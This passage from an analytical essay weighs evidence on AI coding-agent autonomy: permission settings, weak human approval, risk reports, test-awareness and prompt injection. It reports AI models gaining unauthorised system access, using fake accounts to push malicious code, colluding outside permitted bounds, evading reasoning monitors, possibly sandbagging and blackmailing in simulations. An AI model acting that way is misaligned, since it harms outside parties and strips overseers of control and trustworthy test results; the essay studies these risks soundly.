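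Feng and colleagues do not propose mandatory incident reports or a procedure for lowering an agent's certified level after an accident. An autonomy case also covers less than a safety case. It could show that an agent asks its user for approval when it should, but not that the actions it takes without asking are safe. The Cruise car might have passed a comparable test, because it drove and stopped without human help, as a Level 4 car should. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could include an autonomy case in a broader safety case, which would partly address this limitation.

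California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Losing control of a model counts if it results in injury or death, so a developer would probably not have to report an agent that only deleted a company's files.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission seek to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but these powers apply to the model as a whole. Neither law sets up staged permits for agents, so a company in either place could generally let a coding agent stop asking for approval without first showing a regulator how the agent had performed.

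## Claude Code's permission settings and what users approve

Companies that build AI agents choose which permission settings to offer and which one is the default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code previously asked the user before most file changes and commands. In new sessions, a second AI model now checks the agent's actions by default instead. Anthropic defended the change with data on how users had responded to the agent's requests.

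### From approving each action to approving none

Five of Claude Code's settings, which Anthropic calls "permission modes", form a permission ladder. The table lists them beside the nearest settings in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Claude Code mode | What the agent can do without asking the user | Nearest Codex setting |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and propose a plan, with no edits until the user approves it | Read-only |
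| Manual | Little beyond reading; it asks before most edits, commands and network access | Read-only, with requests for approval |
| Accept edits | Create, edit, move and delete files in the working folder | Auto, which also lets Codex run commands in the folder |
| Auto | Most actions, subject to a check by a second AI model | Auto-review |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no check | Full access |

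"Auto" means different things in Codex and Claude Code. Codex's Auto setting still prompts the user whenever the agent tries to work outside the folder or use the network, while Claude Code's auto mode rarely prompts the user for anything.

A sixth Claude Code mode, "don't ask", also avoids prompts, but Anthropic designed it to block any action that would otherwise need one, so an agent that never asks for approval may have very little autonomy.

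Codex has two separate controls. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, for instance to one project folder with no network access, and the operating system enforces that limit. In effect, the sandbox gives the agent an operating domain. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that users had to switch it on, while Codex's was on by default.

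OpenAI added auto-review in April 2026 because frequent prompts were leading users to choose full access or approve commands they didn't fully understand (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). For its own staff, OpenAI keeps Codex inside the sandbox, turns on auto-review and blocks open-ended network access.

### How supervision changes with experience

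In February 2026, when Claude Code still started in manual mode, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work on an instruction until it stops.

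Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around 10 actions per turn. At those averages, an experienced user interrupts roughly once every 110 actions, or once every three sessions.

Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. Anthropic concluded that they hadn't necessarily stopped supervising, but it acknowledged other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may have approved each action because that was the default.

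The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day or more. People who had a bad experience with auto-approve may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions.

Users who give agents more autonomy may not compensate with more oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of 203 surveyed developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

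People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### What an interruption counts

Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). None of the listed categories is specifically about danger, but the list isn't exhaustive and some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

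Interruption counts are therefore as poor a measure of danger as disengagement counts. They treat a user who stops the agent from deleting a database the same as one who gets tired of waiting. If Anthropic made the agent fast enough to eliminate all the interruptions in the 17% group, experienced users' interruption rate would fall from 9% of turns to about 7.5% without the agent becoming any safer. This assumes that experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else.

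Surveys can make dangerous actions look like a more common reason to intervene than counts of interruptions do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers said they had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, and 65% because it had misunderstood the task. These are percentages of developers, while Anthropic's figures are percentages of interruptions. A developer who stops a slow agent every day and a dangerous command once a year would count towards the 34%, but that one command would barely affect Anthropic's figures.

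The interruption count also leaves out harm that nobody sees in time. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that indicated whether the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people can't report what they haven't seen.

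The interruption rate can rise even when users catch fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 turns. In manual mode, its user rejects five of the mistakes at a permission prompt and interrupts the agent for the other five. The user then turns on auto-approve, so there are no prompts to reject, and now interrupts for nine of the mistakes and misses one. The interruption rate has risen from 5% to 9% of turns, as in Anthropic's data, but the user catches one fewer mistake.

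### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic also argued that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called this gap a "deployment overhang". Its evidence included the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggested to Anthropic that users were gradually letting existing models do more of what they already could.

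From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

It then compared these turns with a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this figure was not directly comparable with the length of a turn, because it describes how long a person would need. METR's test also had no human interaction and no real-world consequences.

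This is reasonable evidence that agents could finish longer jobs, but weak evidence that they could do so safely without supervision. An agent with a 50% success rate fails half the time, and the rate doesn't measure how many of those failures would cause damage. Longer turns show how much users allowed, which may have been too much.

Anthropic also took rising interruptions among customers as a sign of active supervision, and falling interventions among staff as a sign that the agent needed less supervision. Both could be true, but if the intervention rate can look good whether it rises or falls, it isn't enough to determine how much autonomy an agent should have.

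Anthropic listed other limits of the study. It covers one company's models over a few months, and its most detailed findings concern software, where people can test the output before they release it. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand. Anthropic expected the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

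### Approving 97% of prompts

To support changing the default, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous prompt could still approve 99.9% of all prompts.

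Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users who question plans but readily approve commands may just be concentrating on the decisions they want to make.

According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had created a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules covered any command that runs a Python program, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so the alternative to an automated check in those sessions was no check.

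### The planted command

Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, and once in each session the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

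The check missed 116 commands, and testers caught only six of them, so having testers review the commands it let through would have added very little protection.

Under the supervised-failure formula, a person who catches 13.6% of an agent's dangerous actions lets 86.4% through, so removing that person would increase serious failures by only about 16%. If the person caught 5%, the increase would be about 5%. Replacing the person who catches 13.6% with a check that catches 89% would cut serious failures to about an eighth, if real dangerous commands resemble the ones in the test.

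The gap between people and the check is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if people let the agent work longer. It does not say how it chose the dangerous commands, and a different set could have been harder for the check to catch. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

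The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, we would expect a similar decline in drivers who stopped watching after many uneventful miles.

The experiment tested one kind of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A developer who approves a bad edit may catch it in a later review, but that review is little help if an approved command has already sent a password to a stranger.

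### Independent experiments and surveys

Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and varied what the prompts showed.

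| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests per person | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most detailed prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

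The share of bad requests probably explains part of the difference. People who get one every few minutes have a reason to keep checking for them, while Anthropic's testers got only one in a whole session. Dangerous requests are presumably even rarer in real work, so Anthropic's experiment is closer to normal use in this respect.

Yan's participants also saw a different kind of request, plain descriptions of everyday actions, and their answers varied widely. Among those asked to approve every action, 79% blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 12% blocked a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would probably have welcomed the call, even though nobody had asked for it.

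Hossain and colleagues showed how much a reviewer's judgment depends on what the approval prompt includes. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. The most detailed prompt shows the user's original restriction and that the file came from raw invoice rows.

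Participants took longer to decide with better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds for the most detailed prompt and 16 seconds for the ordinary one. At that pace, answering 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of arranging it better remained uncertain.

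Showing people fewer prompts may not make them more careful. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the routine actions and sent participants only 10 of the 18, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who saw all 18. But the session took about 11 minutes, so few participants would have had time to get tired of prompts.

Surveys suggest that careless approval isn't confined to paid testers, though they can't measure catch rates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Among the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest. However, 76.6% said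 they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the most likely to do damage.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approvals. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely.

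### The flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison between people and the check used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action.

In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level of severity it tested.

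These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose that 63 of every 100,000 sessions involve serious harm in both manual approval and auto mode. The systems flag all 63 in each mode, along with 937 harmless manual-approval sessions and 2,562 harmless auto-mode sessions. The harmful share would then be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two were equally dangerous. The rate of harm across all sessions would avoid this problem, but Anthropic didn't publish it.

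Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. These differences could favour either mode, since people who turned on auto mode might have been more experienced or might have used it for longer and riskier jobs.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Based on Anthropic's descriptions, only the measures using the planted command and the flagged sessions compared auto mode's check with human approval. Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the check, but their tests didn't measure what people would have approved.

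### Why the default changed

Anthropic changed the default because human review was weak. It didn't argue that a long record without harm justified letting Claude Code work unsupervised. The August evidence compares two supervisors and includes no estimate of how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

If users caught only about one dangerous command in seven, the agent's older record in manual mode was close to what it would have been with no human review. Its rate of harmful actions per task in that mode could therefore have been fairly good evidence about the agent itself, as long as users noticed and reported the harm.

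Google faced a similar problem when its volunteers stopped watching the road, and it gave up on a product that needed drivers' attention. Anthropic kept Claude Code and had software review actions in place of the user. This was probably an improvement for users who were already approving everything, even if the check is much less reliable than 89% in real use.

In February, Anthropic described the agent's own pauses as an important kind of oversight and reported that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In auto mode, Anthropic encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This reduces delays, but users may lose some chances to correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

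Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, and interactive sessions on every plan now start in it. People can still choose manual mode, which is the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

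That advice makes sense only for people who review what they approve. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". A team could test its reviewers by planting commands they should reject. By the failure-free formula, a reviewer would have to catch about 26 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 89%.

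## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic defended Claude Code's new default in August 2026 without establishing how often the agent attempts something harmful. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, addresses that question for its most capable models, but only for the worst outcomes. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. METR agreed in October but found the evidence inadequate, and its main reason for agreeing might not apply to the next model.

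### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic counts a model as misaligned if any processing that could influence its output would strike a fully informed person as unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes don't count, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An agent that wiped a customer's database because it confused two folders would fall outside the definition, so the "low" rating is weak evidence about ordinary accidents. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 had listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of catastrophe.

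The August argument covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in future models and escaping to computers that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic divides the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm it would do if unchecked × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It rates these factors in words instead of numbers, and supports the ratings with eight claims.

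| Claim | Anthropic's main reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't misbehave without leaving signs | In tests, they are bad at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known cases look like attempts to finish a task, not a hidden plan |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Neither earlier models nor tests of the new ones revealed any |
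| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular situations is low | The evidence is similar but weaker, and the models have limited abilities |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Anthropic relies more on this misalignment being unlikely |
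| 7. The eight routes are enough to consider | They cover the serious possibilities that Anthropic could think of |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Hiding it would be difficult, and few people would have a motive |

Claim 3 relies partly on the operating record of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic thinks it would have noticed severe misalignment in those models, and it saw none. It trained the two models the report mainly covers, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, in similar ways, so it concludes that such misalignment is unlikely in them.

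Anthropic has used evidence about earlier models to assess later ones. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, within set limits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview cites "experience with prior models" as part of its evidence.

### METR's reasons for agreeing

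In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

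The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR's agreement is therefore a weak independent check on the facts. Its criticism is stronger evidence, because the reviewers found Anthropic's case inadequate even on the material Anthropic chose to present.

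METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February report, which covered the risk that models could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found that the report didn't show this, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its own agreement on what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A company doesn't yet have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a new model.

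There was already reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had not noticed the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted the search.

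Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the first search also missed. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. That is much better evidence than the first search, but an initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for closer review. The other 98% could easily have included misbehaviour that did not involve internet access.

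Anthropic had already conceded some of METR's points in its report. It warned that models might be better at hiding misbehaviour than it believed, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. It also raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access, but the three reviewers had started under the old terms.

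### A new model can have new abilities

Limited ability can keep harm out of an agent's record, just as an attentive driver keeps crashes out of Tesla's. Suppose an agent attempts something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks, but only one attempt in 100 succeeds. It then causes one serious harm per million tasks. If its successor makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, the rate rises 50-fold, to one per 20,000 tasks. People could not have anticipated this increase from the old agent's harm rate, but they could have from a count of its attempts, provided that they could detect the failed ones.

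Abilities can change unevenly from one model to the next. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only about a month's normal progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a broad index of ability. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Several of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic describes involve interfering with research, so the broad index would have understated the change that mattered most.

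A successor can also behave much better than the model before it. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra would also be more dangerous if it misbehaved. OpenAI rated its cyber ability "Critical", which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

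Some faults do carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in documents about earlier models. Developers have good reason to test a new model for its predecessor's known faults, but the absence of other faults in the old model is weaker evidence that the new one lacks them too.

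Records are also going out of date faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. About 14 weeks passed between the date the risk report covers and METR's review of it. At the doubled pace, the models improve about as much in that time as they used to in 28 weeks. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

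On the same day, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The risk could be low even if Anthropic missed the warning, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. But the more AI contributes to its own development, the less time a company has to act on a warning.

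In its June progress report, METR (2026) favoured assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model when it is released publicly. Anthropic used Model 2 internally and didn't plan to release it, so a review tied to public release would have missed it.

Driving software changes too, and Waymo's crash record combines data from many versions. An update can make a car drive worse or let it drive in new places, but the car can still only steer, brake and accelerate. An agent with access to a command line can already run almost any program. Its main limit is often the model's ability to devise and carry out a harmful sequence of commands, and a new model can remove that limit without anyone changing the agent's permissions.

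### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. It might be hiding something, or it might have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests. Either way, its test results would make it look safer than it is.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast. Transformer reported that Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's improvement from 48% to 0% is also harder to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra may have learned to behave better or may have recognised the test.

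How much this weakens a safety argument depends on which tests the model recognised as well as the percentage. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. Discarding the 411 tests it recognised leaves 589, which raises the limit only to about 0.5%. But this assumes that the model didn't realise the others were tests and that they were as tempting as the ones it recognised. If it recognised mainly the most tempting tests, the 589 passes show only that it behaves well when it has little reason to misbehave.

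METR (2026) warned in March that awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The problem may be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reported more awareness of being tested than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Anthropic argued that this awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz replied that it would undermine them most if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case the tests are meant to catch. He seems right, because a harmless model has no reason to behave differently when it recognises a test, so its results are still accurate.

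The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Although they had access to the same results, they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

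METR's reliance on limited ability doesn't fully avoid this problem, because people also measure ability with tests. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", a line Transformer quoted. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model has done so. OpenAI acknowledged in a clarification added to the card six days after publication that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

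This is much less of a problem with cars. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but its engineers wrote the software to do that. There is no obvious reason why a robotaxi would brake earlier when an inspector is watching. People do act differently when observed, although the Google volunteers texted at the wheel despite knowing about the camera.

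### Copies that fail together

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they all have the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure per day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies will fail each day, and the developer will almost certainly learn of the problem on the first day.

Now suppose the failures share a trigger, such as a confusing change to a popular software library, which appears on 1% of days and makes every copy fail. The average is still ten failures a day, but they arrive 1,000 at a time. The company has a 61% chance of getting through its first 50 days without a failure. Those 50 days would add up to 50,000 days of clean work by individual copies, but the trigger would have had only 50 chances to appear.

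The four Claude incidents all stemmed from a misconfiguration in tests built by the same outside partner, which connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation without access. The copies of Claude didn't all respond in the same way. The first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A few thousand tests would probably miss a failure that rare, but a company that ran the same set-up 141,000 times a day could expect about three incidents daily.

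Copies can also influence one another. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which many OpenAI agents communicated and worked together outside their permitted bounds. A record of agents working alone would be poor evidence of how they behave in a group.

Using models from several companies would probably reduce shared failures, but not eliminate them. In 2025, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, in simulations with models from across the industry. They have since reported four more kinds of failure, including covert changes to code. The scenarios were designed to put models under pressure, so they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

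Cars largely share this problem. Three Waymo cars drove into the same freeway closure on the same night, and a fault in one car's software is usually in thousands of others. Shared software also speeds up repairs, since one update can reach nearly every car, as Tesla's recall did. But a car has to reach a dangerous place before it can fail there, which spreads many failures out over time, while copies of an agent can receive the same bad instruction within seconds.

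### Surroundings that contain attackers

Agents read emails, web pages and code written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in that material in the hope that the agent will follow them, a technique called prompt injection. An agent's record on harmless material does little to predict how it will respond to such an attack. Suppose an agent has handled 100,000 ordinary emails without a serious failure. The 3/n rule suggests that it will fail on fewer than three in 100,000 emails of the same kind. But an attacker could try 1,000 hostile emails on a private copy of the agent and send only the one that worked, and the agent's failure rate on that email might be close to 100%.

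Automated checks have the same weakness. Taneja and Weber's own gate missed nearly half of the dangerous commands they had reworded, and an attacker needs only one version to get through.

AI models are also making it easier to mount capable attacks. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and put malware into code repositories in AISI's simulations. A coding agent that reviews contributions from strangers could face the same kind of pressure, but its record from a private repository would contain no such attempts.

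Attackers could also target self-driving cars by blocking a robotaxi, tampering with a road sign or trying to break into a fleet's computers, and California requires companies to address cybersecurity in their safety cases. But most people a car encounters on the road aren't trying to make it crash, and someone who wants to fool its sensors usually has to be nearby. Someone attacking AI agents can send the same message from another continent to every agent that reads a public mailing list.
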